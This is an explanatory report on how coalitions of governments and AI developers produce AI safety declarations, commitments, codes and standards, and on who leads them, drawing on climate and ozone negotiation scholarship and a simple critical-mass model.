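# Leadership and norm-writing in coalitions of states and AI developers on AI safety standards

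## What are these coalitions, and what do they produce?

Since the autumn of 2023, governments and AI companies have endorsed a series of shared declarations, promises, codes of conduct and principles on the safety of advanced AI. The groups behind them are coalitions in a loose sense, made up of states, developers (companies that build AI models) or both. Some have no standing organisation, only a document and a list of names.

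Accounts of these coalitions usually start with the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 signatory nations included the United States and China, according to Fox News (*King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit*). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) locates particular safety risks at the "frontier", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best in existence, along with some narrower systems that could also cause harm. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models. According to the chair's statement, published by the UK Government, the participants also accepted that a single summit could not settle the matter. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and other convenors began producing their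 own texts.

### From a norm to a law

These texts differ most in how hard they press on anyone. One demand shows the range: test the model before release.

At its weakest, this is a norm, a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave. A norm applies to every developer without anyone drafting or signing it, but a developer that releases a dangerous model untested faces only criticism. People with little else in common state this norm, which is one sign that it is spreading. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. The Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland, contain nearly the same idea. According to ABC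 Color's summary in *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA* (2026), capabilities that could do grave or irreversible harm must undergo rigorous tests.

A declaration states a norm and lists who supports it. Governments usually write declarations, which bind them politically at most. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers call on companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Despite the word "mandatory", no company signed, the governments did not promise to legislate, and there is no penalty. Companies can therefore ignore the call without breaking a promise, although a signatory state would look inconsistent if it let an untested model onto its market.

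A commitment applies only to the parties that sign it, and they are the ones who must carry it out. Convenors and companies typically negotiate the wording. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers undertook to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and to publish the frameworks they would use. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026 made a more guarded promise. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A developer could therefore decline a test and argue that it had kept its promise. Even a clear breach would bring only bad publicity and perhaps some uncomfortable meetings with officials. In *AI firms sign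 Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth, and noted that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

A code of practice sets out the steps a developer should take to keep a safety promise. Independent experts drafted the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. Signatories agree to evaluate their most capable models before placing them on the European market and to document the results for the regulator. A developer that signs but skips the tests loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with EU law. Signing is voluntary, but developers that refuse, as Meta did, still have to meet the law's requirements. The Hiroshima code of the G7 (the group of seven large advanced economies) also covers evaluation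 before deployment, but no statute backs it, so a breach can damage only a developer's reputation.

The next kind of document is the technical standard, a specification detailed enough for someone to check a product or a practice against it. It has to settle questions that a vaguer document can leave open, such as whether a company has "released" a model that its own staff have used for months, which abilities a tester should look for, with what tools and over how many attempts, and what result is bad enough to stop a launch. Committees of specialists settle these questions inside standards bodies, under procedures that give some participants more say than others. A standard isn't binding by itself, but it gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislator refers to it. A company that fails it can then lose the sale or the certificate. In Paris, the signatories promised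 a common evaluation framework that common technical standards "would" support, so this work was still at the announcement stage in November 2026.

Legislators write laws, which bind every company within their scope, whether or not the company agrees. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. States can also bind one another by treaty. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists one example, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it affects developers only through what those states then do domestically.

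A demand doesn't have to move through these rungs in order. The EU passed its law first and then had experts write the code. One document can also contain several rungs. The Paris signatories open with shared beliefs, go on to promises by developers, and then commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The strength of that last commitment, though it sounds like law, depends entirely on which standards each authority has adopted, and an authority that has adopted none has nothing to enforce.

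### Who takes part

Governments convene most of these coalitions but disagree about what they should achieve. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body and France's foreign minister asked for an international framework, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation. Kerry and colleagues expect such differences to limit cooperation in wider groups, while allies with similar outlooks can cooperate deeply. Events in autumn 2023 partly fit this expectation, as the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct in the same week that 28 countries, including rivals, agreed a general declaration. But the comparison is weak support because the G7 leaders were writing rules for companies and gave up little themselves.

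There are few frontier developers because few organisations can afford to train frontier models. The texts concern these developers' conduct, and the developers help write some of them. Speaking to the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that laboratories should not make the most important decisions alone, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents.

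AI safety or security institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Kerry and colleagues trace the institutes' network to the Bletchley summit. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories give it the task of making test methods and results easier to compare across countries. China has the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose staff helped write the World Internet Conference report. Standards bodies also take part, and the British Standards Institution contributed to the same report.

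Researchers supply much of the evidence. A UN scientific panel released a brief on loss of human control as Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control at UN headquarters, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports the Paris text. Civil society groups mostly press the coalitions from outside, as CeSIA did, but the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts discussions on international affairs, has run its own process. It organised the Dumfries House meeting. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the foundation then developed the principles in confidential talks with the participants.

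Many of the states that ask for testing have little capacity to do it or check it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The group cautions that the assessment is not a ranking, and a study of public information can miss what governments do in private. Still, it suggests that governments have made declarations before building the capacity to carry them out.

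People draw opposite lessons from that. The signatories of the Call ask UN member states to explore creating a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues judged consolidation premature. They argued that AI changes too fast and touches too many interests for one body, and that overlapping forums give resilience because some will keep going when others fail, and governments can learn from the difference. Their argument is convincing on setting up forums but less so on verification, because overlapping declarations cannot replace a competent tester with access to the model.

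### The main texts

Most of the texts have no legal force, and the one with a clear link to binding law comes from the EU. The White House Accord is voluntary. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding".

| Text | Date | Convenor | Kinds of signatory | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
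| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Japan, as G7 president | G7 leaders, for developers to follow | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | United Kingdom | States (28 in the count of Fox News) | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | Developers (16 at launch) | None |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | 11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | States and regional organisations | None |
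| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | European Commission | Developers | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration | February 2026 | India | States and international organisations | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Finland and Norway | Leaders and ministers of 20 states; the European Commission's president | None |
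| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | United States | The US president and six companies | None |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | France | Nine states and nine companies in the list of the Government of the Netherlands | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation | Contributors from companies, government, universities and charities | None |

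Sources disagree about what the November text is called and who signed it. The French presidency published it as a "Call", in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as a "Declaration". Stanciuc counted six signatory states and ten companies, while the Dutch list has nine of each. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the Élysée said that others could still join, which might explain the added states but hardly the missing company. Arab48 also names the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron's meeting. Those eight and France are the nine states on the Dutch list, so someone may have counted attendance as signing.

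Taking part in a meeting is different from signing its statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in that meeting, but the United States did not sign. The Norwegian Government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* lists Vice President J. D. Vance among the participants at the February 2025 summit, and the United States did not sign that statement either. It is unclear what signing the Dumfries House Principles would mean. Press reports name companies that worked on the text, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, says it aims to frame values and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised it for looking "beyond regulation", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), but Google had not signed the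 Paris text a month earlier.

### Three puzzles

It is not obvious who leads. Neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer, yet their Call drew in leaders from 18 other countries. King Charles controls no chips or models either. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute attributed the king's pull partly to royal glamour and partly to Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China, in an Associated Press story that WSOC-TV carried as *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed in Washington but are absent from the Paris list. If leadership is influence that followers accept over a group's aims or text, small states and convenors seem to have some of it, and so does a government with power over the companies concerned.

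The Paris signatories want independent evaluation partly to build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". The leaders behind the Call start from the claim that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Both reasons support testing before release, but they could lead to different demands. A coalition that wants buyers to trust the product might accept published scores, while one that cares about human control might insist on a power to stop the launch. It is an open question whether the stated reasons shape the demands or only justify demands the parties had already settled on.

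Drafting may also change who leads. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway backed both the September Call and the November declaration. In September they supported mandatory testing before deployment, with sufficient access for evaluators. In November, when nine companies also signed, they accepted evaluation "where appropriate", with no guarantee of access. They also gained provisions that the Call lacked, such as a promise by developers to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training. Comparing the finished texts cannot show whether the companies led the drafting, who proposed each change, or what the others got for agreeing to it. The texts also had different convenors and purposes, which may explain some of the differences.

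## What counts as leadership in a coalition, and what kinds are there?

Leading a coalition means influencing its shared aims or text in a way the other members accept. Having the best AI models in the world is not enough if a country has no influence on what the others sign. Getting its wording into a document by leaving them no real choice is not leadership either. Scholars developed most of these ideas by studying environmental treaties, where the leaders were usually states or their negotiators, so applying them to AI texts and to companies is an inference.

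### Influence that followers accept

In *Rethinking leadership*, a study of how the United States and China behaved in the talks that produced the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, Robyn Eckersley defines leadership as "legitimated" asymmetrical influence. The influence is asymmetrical because the leader shapes the result more than the others do, and legitimated because the others consent, or at least acquiesce, to a purpose they regard as the group's and not only the leader's.

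Eckersley argues against Arild Underdal's older, looser definition of leadership as any asymmetrical relationship in which one actor guides or directs others towards a goal over a period of time. She objects that this allows any goal and any method, so a dictator would count as a leader and anyone who obeyed him as a follower. On her account, people who comply under coercion are not followers. A dominant power may lead some countries and coerce the rest, and an analyst should describe those as two different relationships.

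She sets a low bar for consent. In the UN climate talks, a state consents if it raises no objection when the final text reaches the closing session, and she accepts that weak states often stay silent because bad rules are usually better than none. That blurs the line between leading and dominating, since a state with no decent alternative is close to being a state under pressure. The distinction is still useful if one asks whether the follower could have refused without serious harm to itself. Refusing to sign a voluntary AI declaration usually has few consequences. The United States, for instance, suffered no obvious penalty for staying out of the Paris statement of February 2025. A signature on such a text is therefore fairly good evidence of consent, but poor evidence that the signatory will do anything burdensome.

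Eckersley also separates leadership from similar roles. A chair has recognised authority to run the meeting, which differs from persuading anyone to accept a proposal. A successful bargainer treats other people's wishes only as obstacles. A norm entrepreneur, someone who campaigns for a new norm, may become a leader by persuading others, but Eckersley thinks this rarely succeeds in a divided group. A front-runner simply goes first or does the most.

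The climate case shows why the last distinction matters. Eckersley judges that China had the stronger domestic climate performance but that the United States led for longer and on more of the Paris Agreement's core. In 2013, American negotiators proposed that each country define its own contribution to cutting emissions. The idea entered that year's Warsaw decision and then the agreement, while the European Union had to give up its demand for legally binding targets. China mostly defended its position until the final year, but it shared one success with the United States when the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" went from their joint statement of November 2014 into the agreement's central provisions.

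Tracing wording by date in this way gives good evidence of influence, and it would work equally well on AI texts if the drafts were public. But it can give too much credit to whoever first wrote down an idea that many already liked. Eckersley notes that the American formula appealed especially to China and India, so part of the American achievement was to propose something that the countries most likely to refuse could accept.

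### Being ahead in technology is different

*Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) defines leadership as a relationship in which a state builds and maintains influence by setting and enforcing the rules, standards and frameworks that guide work on a technology. Commentators on AI often leave out the followers and call a country the leader because its laboratories or chip companies are ahead, which the paper calls "leading". The paper illustrates the difference with athletics. Usain Bolt beat everyone for a decade, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe also won Olympic gold medals, and later, as president of World Athletics, he could change how the sport was run.

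They define following as aligning oneself with the leader's direction or standards, which is different from imitating the leader or buying from it. Toyota studied Ford's assembly lines closely and imported American machinery, but Japanese companies wanted to overtake the Americans, and eventually did. On this view, a ministry that buys American chips has not accepted American rules on AI, and a company that copies a rival's published safety method has not necessarily accepted the rival's aims. Market share is a bad measure of leadership for the same reason. Huawei sold capable and inexpensive 5G equipment in many countries, but several of them later followed the United States and restricted or banned it after an American campaign.

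The distinction is sound, but Fang and Zhang have trouble keeping to it. They count Southeast Asian countries that take broadband networks and data centres through China's Digital Silk Road as followers of China, although by their own distinction this looks a lot like procurement. They defend this by saying that the infrastructure comes with Chinese-led AI standards embedded in it. But a government that receives a standard with its equipment hasn't obviously agreed to the standard. It would be better evidence if the government later defended the standard at a meeting where it was free to oppose it.

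They are stricter with the European Union, which they describe as leading in the ethical regulation of AI without being a leader, because few countries outside it truly follow its model. That judgment concerns states and doesn't settle whether foreign companies change their conduct to keep access to European customers. Fang and Zhang include enforcement in their definition of leadership, which is in some tension with Eckersley's view. She would say that a rule that holds only because someone enforces it shows power, not leadership. Her view better fits coalitions whose texts have no legal force.

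### Three ways to lead

Oran Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) is the usual starting point for sorting leaders into kinds. It examines why some attempts to create an international regime, a set of rules and institutions for a particular problem, succeed while others fail. Young defines leaders as individuals who help the parties overcome a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to hold back. Developers may face this problem over safety testing. All of them might prefer that everyone test thoroughly, but none wants to be the only one delaying a release.

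Young distinguished structural, intellectual and entrepreneurial leadership. *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance*, a handbook chapter by Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues, explains how researchers now use these three categories.

Structural leadership works through material resources. In environmental politics these are mostly money and access to a large market, but a state's share of the problem also counts, since an emissions agreement without the biggest emitters achieves little. Similarly, a government whose companies train frontier models has a structural position in any AI coalition, because a text that leaves those companies out fails to cover most of what it is meant to govern. Controlling chips or a large market also gives a government a structural position.

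Intellectual leadership, or knowledge-based leadership, means producing and spreading knowledge about a problem, its causes and its possible solutions. A researcher leads in this way if she persuades governments that a certain test reveals a dangerous ability and they write the test into their standard. Young held that interested parties try to control ideas, but that ideas can still have an influence independent of those parties' interests.

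Entrepreneurial, or strategic, leadership relies on diplomatic skill in convening, timing and putting together a package that everyone can accept. Liefferink and colleagues compare two hosts of UN climate summits: Denmark, which was relatively ineffective in making the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, and France, which was highly effective in preparing the 2015 agreement. Both had the advantages of a host, which suggests that skill made a difference. The comparison doesn't prove this, because France also had a much easier task once the United States and China had announced their joint position.

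Eckersley's survey of the literature shows that later authors have renamed the kinds of leadership and added new ones. The same word can mean different things in different papers.

| Kind of leadership | Young's name | Other names | What the leader supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Structural | — | Money, market access, technology, or the threat of withholding them |
| Knowledge-based | Intellectual | Cognitive, ideational | Concepts, evidence and methods |
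| Strategic | Entrepreneurial | Instrumental, problem-solving | Meetings, timing, compromises and packages |
| By example | Not in his list | Directional, unilateral, exemplary | A first move that others can copy |

Some lists also include "institutional" leadership, which means supporting the bodies that make cooperation easier. In practice that support is money, expertise or organising work, so it doesn't need its own category. Morton (2017) calls for "custodial stewardship" that aligns interests with long-term goals, but this describes what leaders should aim for more than how they get others to follow.

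Young considered adding charismatic leadership but rejected it because he saw no evidence that force of personality played a significant role in this kind of international bargaining. King Charles's AI meeting at Dumfries House is closer to strategic leadership than to charismatic leadership, because the king mainly offered an invitation that people wanted to accept and did not impose a vision on followers, as a charismatic leader in Young's sense does.

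### Is setting an example a fourth kind?

Suppose a developer lets outside testers examine its model before anyone asks, and several rivals do the same within a year. Supporters of a fourth category would say the developer led without offering, arguing for or brokering anything.

But the rivals must have had some reason for copying it. They may have learned that outside testing costs less than they feared, in which case the developer supplied evidence and the leadership was knowledge-based. Or business customers may have started to prefer tested models, so that rivals faced losing sales, and then the pressure was structural. If the developer's staff spent the year bringing the rivals together, they were leading strategically. Finally, the rivals may have been willing all along but afraid to go first, and the developer's move reassured them. In that case they followed because of the example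 itself, so leadership by example is a separate kind. But it is narrow and hard to detect, because outsiders seldom know what a company was privately willing to do.

The climate evidence suggests that setting an example mostly adds credibility to other kinds of leadership. Eckersley thinks that it is rarely enough on its own in a highly contested negotiation, and her finding that the Americans led despite having the weaker domestic record suggests that it isn't necessary either. Liefferink and colleagues are more favourable and accept exemplary leadership as a fourth type. But they also distinguish leaders, who want followers, from pioneers, who adopt strict policies mainly for domestic reasons and can set an example without meaning to.

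They add a category, symbolic leaders, for actors that urge others to act while doing little themselves. Their example is the European Union in the climate politics of the early 1990s. It is hard to say whether Finland and Norway belong in this category. Neither country has a frontier developer, so they lose almost nothing by calling for mandatory testing. They could still refuse to let untested foreign models onto their markets, and whether they do would be a fairer measure of their seriousness.

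### Is leadership just good bargaining?

In 1995 the political scientist Raino Malnes complained that the important contributions to this literature did not clearly distinguish leaders from ordinary bargainers. The criticism is serious because every negotiator uses promises, threats and package deals. If a company offers to publish its test results in return for softer wording on outside access, and the coalition agrees, calling the company a leader seems to add nothing.

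Malnes's own view, as Eckersley reports it, is that a leader acts on behalf of a larger group and promotes collective goals. This definition is clear in theory but hard to apply, since outsiders can't inspect motives and most negotiators have mixed ones. Eckersley doesn't require altruism, but she looks for conduct that would be odd in someone who cared only about getting the best deal, such as reaching out to opponents, giving up something to keep them in, and refraining from actions at home that undermine the common aim. The imagined company would look more like a leader if it had also worked to get its rivals the access to test methods that they needed before they could sign.

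This answer works better for some kinds of leadership than for others. A scientist whose evidence changes a government's view of its own interests does something an ordinary bargainer does not. A broker who invents a compromise between two other parties also does more than pursue a position, although a broker with a stake in the outcome might not. Structural leadership is the most vulnerable to Malnes's objection. Eckersley goes further and complains that the usual notion of it includes outright coercion.

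She accepts that material help can be part of real leadership. Climate finance, for example, can enable poorer countries to do what they already want to do, and those countries see it as a responsibility of the rich ones. Helping a government that wants to test AI models but lacks the staff and computers would be similar. Making chip deliveries conditional on signing an agreement would be much harder to defend as leadership, especially if the buyer had no other supplier. Many cases will fall between these two, so it seems better to say how much choice the follower had than to argue over whether to call it leadership.

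### Whom do followers recognise as leaders?

*The Legitimacy of Leadership in International Climate Change Negotiations*, by Karlsson, Hjerpe and colleagues, used surveys of participants at three consecutive annual UN climate summits, starting in 2008. The surveys asked whom participants recognised as leaders and what led them to support one candidate over another. *Climate change leaders and followers* (Parker, Karlsson and Hjerpe, 2015) added a survey from a fourth summit. Both studies found that recognition was fragmented, with no single clear leader, and that participants cared most about whether a candidate seemed devoted to the common good.

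Parker, Karlsson and Hjerpe also compared the four kinds of leadership. According to Eckersley, participants ranked structural leadership, the ability to provide resources and inducements to address a problem, last. This challenges the assumption that the side with the money or the technology will lead, although the ranking only shows what people say they look for. A delegate whose government changed its position after a promise of funds has little reason to write that on a questionnaire when "the common good" is the respectable answer.

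Changes in recognition over time are more persuasive evidence than the stated reasons. The surveys continued until 2015 and produced 3,661 completed questionnaires. An open-ended question let respondents name as many leaders as they liked, or none. In 2008, at the end of the Bush administration, 19% of national delegates named the United States, against 58% for the European Union and 50% for China. A year later, with Barack Obama in office, the American share had more than doubled. American diplomacy had changed far more in those twelve months than American wealth or emissions, so material power alone cannot explain whom delegates recognised as leaders.

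These numbers are limited because the researchers could not draw a random sample at a diplomatic conference, and some respondents may have read "a leading role" as meaning power or importance. Respondents also tended to recognise leaders from their own part of the world. Recognition is also different from influence over a text. The European Union was the most widely recognised leader in 2008, yet the accord that emerged from Copenhagen a year later followed American and Chinese preferences more closely than European ones. A similar survey of AI coalitions would be useful, but researchers would still need the drafts to see who influenced the text.

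### How to tell whether someone led

Taken together, these arguments suggest a test with three steps. The test is a synthesis, and none of the scholars above states it in this form. Anyone who claims that a particular actor led a coalition should be able to show:

1. **The resource.** The actor had something that others needed or valued, such as a market, a body of evidence, or the trust of parties who did not trust one another.
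2. **The behaviour.** The actor used it in pursuit of the coalition's aim, for instance by offering access, circulating a method or proposing a compromise.
3. **The change.** Followers accepted something that they would not otherwise have accepted, or accepted it sooner.

The third step is the hardest. Liefferink and colleagues warn that different actors may adopt similar policies independently. They cite Diarmuid Torney's definition, under which an actor follows only if it adopts a policy with reference to someone else's earlier adoption. Such a reference can help show that an actor followed, as can early drafts or a record of what a government wanted before the supposed leader approached it. Young observed that leaders affect when the parties close a deal and what it contains, as well as whether they reach one.

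On the public evidence, the Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched meets only part of the test for leadership. The two governments supplied a text and an occasion to endorse it, and other leaders joined. Outsiders don't know whether those leaders changed their views or would have endorsed much the same text from any respectable convenor.

### The ozone negotiations

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a good case to practise on because it succeeded and had a visible negotiator. In the mid-1970s, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer of the atmosphere that blocks harmful radiation. Richard Benedick, who had a personal interest in the story, recalled in a 2001 address to the American Physical Society that the theory met derision and heated debate before it proved true. He became the chief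 American negotiator in the summer of 1986, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), and a little over a year later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which controlled eight chemicals.

The United States had such a large market that foreign manufacturers often had to meet American product standards. It had also been among the first countries to recognise the danger, and along with some Nordic states it had banned CFCs from most aerosols, as the Journal notes, so its demands were credible. Benedick had none of these advantages himself, but he had the authority to speak for a government that did. Young insists on studying individuals because a state's power has no effect in a negotiation until someone finds a use for it.

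An oral history from ADST, a collection of American diplomats' recollections, gives some evidence of how Benedick's delegation behaved. His deputy in the final session recalls being responsible for Article 2 of the protocol (controls on the chemicals), Article 4 (restrictions on trade in them with countries that stay outside) and Article 5 (extra time for developing countries to comply).

The trade restriction is structural, since a country that refuses to join loses access to the members' markets. The extra time is a concession that makes a strict rule acceptable to countries that need longer to meet it, and combining the two in one text is strategic work. One delegation, under one head, was therefore leading in two ways. The deputy is describing who handled the three articles for one side, which does not show that the Americans invented all three.

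Article 4 also shows that the same provision can coerce one country and help another. Governments that joined only to keep their export trade were complying under pressure, while those that already wanted controls but feared that production would move abroad got the protection they needed to follow.

The evidence on the last step is more mixed. Benedick (2005), in testimony to the US Senate, stressed that governments accepted substantial short-term costs to prevent a danger that still rested on theory. If so, some outside influence probably changed what they did, but the Americans were not the only possible source. Falkner (2005) argues that leading chemical companies such as DuPont and ICI helped shape governments' negotiating positions, and that the industry first opposed and later supported binding international rules. A government needs less persuading once its main producer has dropped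 its objections. The Johnson Institute at the University of Pittsburgh describes Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, as the protocol's facilitator, so he may have done some of the brokering that people credit to Benedick.

Young qualified the American success in a footnote, observing that the scientific case against CFCs was gaining ground in Germany and that this weakened Germany's common position with Britain and France. On that reading, the scientists changed the German view, and the American negotiators benefited from a split they had not created on their own. Exploiting such a split still takes skill, and without it the protocol might have come later or been weaker. It is therefore reasonable to credit the United States with structural and strategic leadership on the protocol's timing and content, and researchers with knowledge-based leadership. Benedick's personal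 share is harder to establish, because a historian would need to know what the German delegation was prepared to accept before he began pressing it and what it accepted afterwards.

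## How does control of models, chips and markets turn into leadership?

Structural leadership usually works by changing what others gain by joining an agreement or lose by staying out, as the trade restriction in the Montreal Protocol did. A leader can promise members a benefit, threaten outsiders with a loss, or stay out itself, leaving the others with an agreement that achieves much less.

### How a leader changes the sums

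The economist Thomas Schelling's critical-mass model, from the 1970s, quantifies a collective action problem and shows how much a powerful member can change. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose some governments are considering an agreement to test AI models before release. Joining costs each member 5 in testers, computers and delayed products. Each member also makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to every government, inside or outside the agreement. With n members, each member gets n − 5 and each outsider gets n.

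With five members, each only breaks even. With six or more, each does better than it would with no agreement, so six is the critical mass. But an outsider has no reason to join. It gets 6 when there are six members, and would get 7 − 5 = 2 as the seventh. Joining leaves it 4 worse off whatever the size of the coalition, because it gives up 5 and gains only 1 from its own membership. For the same reason, a member would gain 4 by leaving.

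A leader might give up 5 to join but provide a benefit of 4 to everyone, perhaps because most frontier developers are in its territory. With this leader and two followers, each follower gets 4 + 2 − 5 = 1, so the leader reduces the number of followers needed from six to two. An outsider still loses a net 4 by joining, though, unless the leader imposes a penalty of more than 4 for staying out or offers a reward of more than 4 that only members receive.

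| Coalition | Each ordinary member gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider's gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, no leader | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Six members, no leader | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| Leader and two followers | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| Leader and two followers, with a penalty of 5 for outsiders | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The leader's absence matters for the same reason. If the leader leaves a coalition with two followers, each follower's payoff falls from 1 to −3, and they need four new members to make it positive again. They might accept extensive rewriting of the standards to prevent that.

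The model assumes that all followers are alike, that each new member adds as much as the last, that everyone knows the numbers, and that governments that join do what they promised. It also assumes that the leader loses nothing by imposing the penalty, that everyone believes it will do so, and that governments care only about their own total, not whether a rival gets more. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI. The assumption that joining is a burden is probably the most misleading, because signing a typical AI declaration requires almost nothing of a government. Such a declaration doesn't need a critical mass of signatories, and a long list of them is little evidence of anyone's power.

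Outsiders also get the full benefit in this version. Suppose instead that members accept one another's test results, which saves each member 1 for every other member. A sixth government that joins five others then gets 6 − 5 + 5 = 6, compared with 5 if it stays out. Once the coalition reaches that size, governments gain by joining even without a penalty for staying out, and it can grow by itself. A leader with a large market could help the coalition reach that size by being one of the first to recognise the results.

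### American refusals and the White House Accord

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, although China, India and dozens of others signed. Vice President Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security. Because their reasons differed, the shared refusal doesn't necessarily mean that Britain was following the United States.

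The others signed without the United States, as the model predicts when signing demands little. The United States may still have influenced the text, if the French hosts softened it in the hope of an American signature, but we can't tell from the finished statement. Safety was already less prominent than at Bletchley. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that the organisers had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" and that many participants thought the event resembled a trade show.

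A state that stays out also loses influence over the rules. Morton (2017), in *Political Leadership and Global Governance*, recounts how the United States took control of the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and then withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven countries went ahead with the agreement the next year but suspended about twenty provisions, many of which American negotiators had wanted.

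Washington has more power over companies on its own territory than over foreign governments, and it used some of that power in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each of the six companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each company should also bring in an external auditor or evaluator and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The text doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they must test. No agency supervises the companies, and there is no penalty for non-compliance.

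The companies may not have given anything up. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that they already did all of this and had publicly demanded stricter rules that same month. If so, the Accord fails the test of whether followers accepted something they would otherwise have refused. The criticism seems a little too strong, because commissioning an occasional evaluation is different from having an auditor whose reports go to the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reports that the companies have since accepted deadlines, agreeing on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A company that hires its first such auditor this winter will have changed its conduct, and the government could claim some of the credit.

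The companies had reasons to please the government. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also been investigating several AI companies for weeks, which it disclosed the day after the signing. The companies may also have expected to benefit from later regulation. AI Central points to a line in the Accord suggesting that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", and argues that the signatories would then have written rules they already met, while smaller competitors would have to pay to catch up. Outsiders don't know which of these considerations mattered. The threat of an investigation would make the signatures weaker evidence of consent, and the prospect of favourable rules would make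 them look more like an ordinary bargain.

The Accord offers other governments nothing to join. Some developers have called for an American-led coalition, but President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Chips and exports

American officials have been more willing to offer technology than rules. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an export programme that would combine American AI products with those of leading companies in partner countries, with public finance and a technical corps to help with deployment. This is a promise in the model's sense only if buyers must accept something in return, such as a testing rule, and the programme seems to be mainly about sales. Partners also worry that Washington could try to win a diplomatic dispute by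 using a "kill switch" on systems they depend on. This gives governments a reason to build or buy their own, although the Atlantic Council judged in early 2026 that a real move away from American infrastructure was a risk but had mostly not happened yet.

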